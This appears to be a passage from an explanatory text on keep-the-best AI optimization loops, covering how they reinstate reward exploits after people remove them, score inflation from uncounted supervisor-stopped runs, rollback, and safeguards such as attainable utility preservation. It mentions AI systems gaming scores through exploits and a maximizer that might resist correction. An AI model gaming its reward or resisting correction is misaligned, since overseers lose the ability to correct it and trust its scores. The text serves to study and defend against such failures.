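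Leaving interrupted runs out of the score can create a different problem. Suppose one policy scores 90 in every run, while another scores 100 in half its runs and would score 20 in the rest. If a supervisor stops all the bad runs and the team doesn't count them, the second policy averages 100, so the loop favors it even though it depends on a supervisor to prevent its failures.

### When people close an exploit

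A keep-the-best loop can also undo a correction even when no policy plans ahead or resists being corrected. Suppose the incumbent scores 98 by using an exploit. A programmer removes the exploit, and the corrected program scores 91. The acceptance rule rejects the corrected program because it scores lower than the incumbent.

If someone makes the corrected program the incumbent by hand, its score of 91 becomes the score to beat. The old program still scores 98, so the loop will accept the exploit if the proposer suggests it again. This may happen quickly if the old program is still in an archive or in the examples the proposer sees. A loop that restores its best version after repeated rejections, as *TDAD* did, could bring the exploit back automatically.

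The team therefore has to change the score so that the exploit no longer pays. Suppose the exploit program scores 60 under the new rules. If the loop still has its old score of 98 on record, every honest candidate will lose to a number that no longer means anything. The loop will keep the exploit and reject a program that scores 95. The team also has to score the incumbent again:

| What the team changes | Score on record for the exploit | Score of the corrected program | What the loop keeps |
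|---|---|---|---|
| Only the program | 98 | 91 | The exploit |
| The program and the scoring rule | 98 | 91 | The exploit |
| The program, the scoring rule and the stored score | 60 | 91 | The corrected program |

Antipov and Doerr found that a search copes better with random errors if it reuses stored scores instead of recomputing them. This assumes that the score keeps measuring the same thing. If the scoring rule changes, the whole archive needs to be rescored once, because behaviors derived from an exploit may have inherited it.

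A maximizer with the old goal might resist the same correction because it predicts a lower score. The loop reverses the correction without predicting anything, through its ordinary comparison of scores. This failure is easier to fix, since people can change the scoring rule and the records without resistance. It is also easy to overlook, because the logged score would rise from 91 back to 98, which looks like progress.

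### Returning to a known version

The same records give keep-the-best systems an advantage. If a loop stores each accepted version, people can return to an earlier one as soon as they notice a problem, without retraining, and they know how that version performed in its tests. With a policy that changes continuously, people can do this only if someone has saved copies.

The loop has to store more than the best version so that the team can recover from an exploit. Suppose it accepts programs with scores of 80, 86, 90 and 98, and the last one is an exploit. If the loop keeps only the highest-scoring program, the exploit is the only version left. With a full history, the team can go back to the program that scored 90, provided the team can tell where the exploit began.

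Restoring the old program does not fix the score that rewarded the exploit. If one proposal in 200 contains the exploit, a loop that runs twelve experiments an hour will find it again after about 17 hours on average. The team can use that time to repair the score.

Restoring a program also doesn't undo its effects on the world. Turner gives the example of a factory robot breaking expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward function. The designers can correct the reward immediately, but the equipment stays broken. Turner's proposed safeguard, attainable utility preservation, penalizes an agent for changing its ability to complete a range of other tasks. Breaking the equipment would make many of those tasks impossible, so the agent has a reason to avoid it. In small grid worlds, the penalty led to cautious but effective behavior even when the other tasks were random.

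Changes to a learning system can also make it worse at learning. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes a learner that fits curves to data and may add a more complex term whenever this raises its own measure of utility. Each addition can look like an improvement, but without a limit on complexity, the learner can reach a point where no fixed amount of data guarantees that it will learn well. The paper proposes accepting a change only if it improves results on separate data by a set margin and keeps complexity below a cap. The cap prevents the problem, whereas a team could return to a simpler version only after noticing it.
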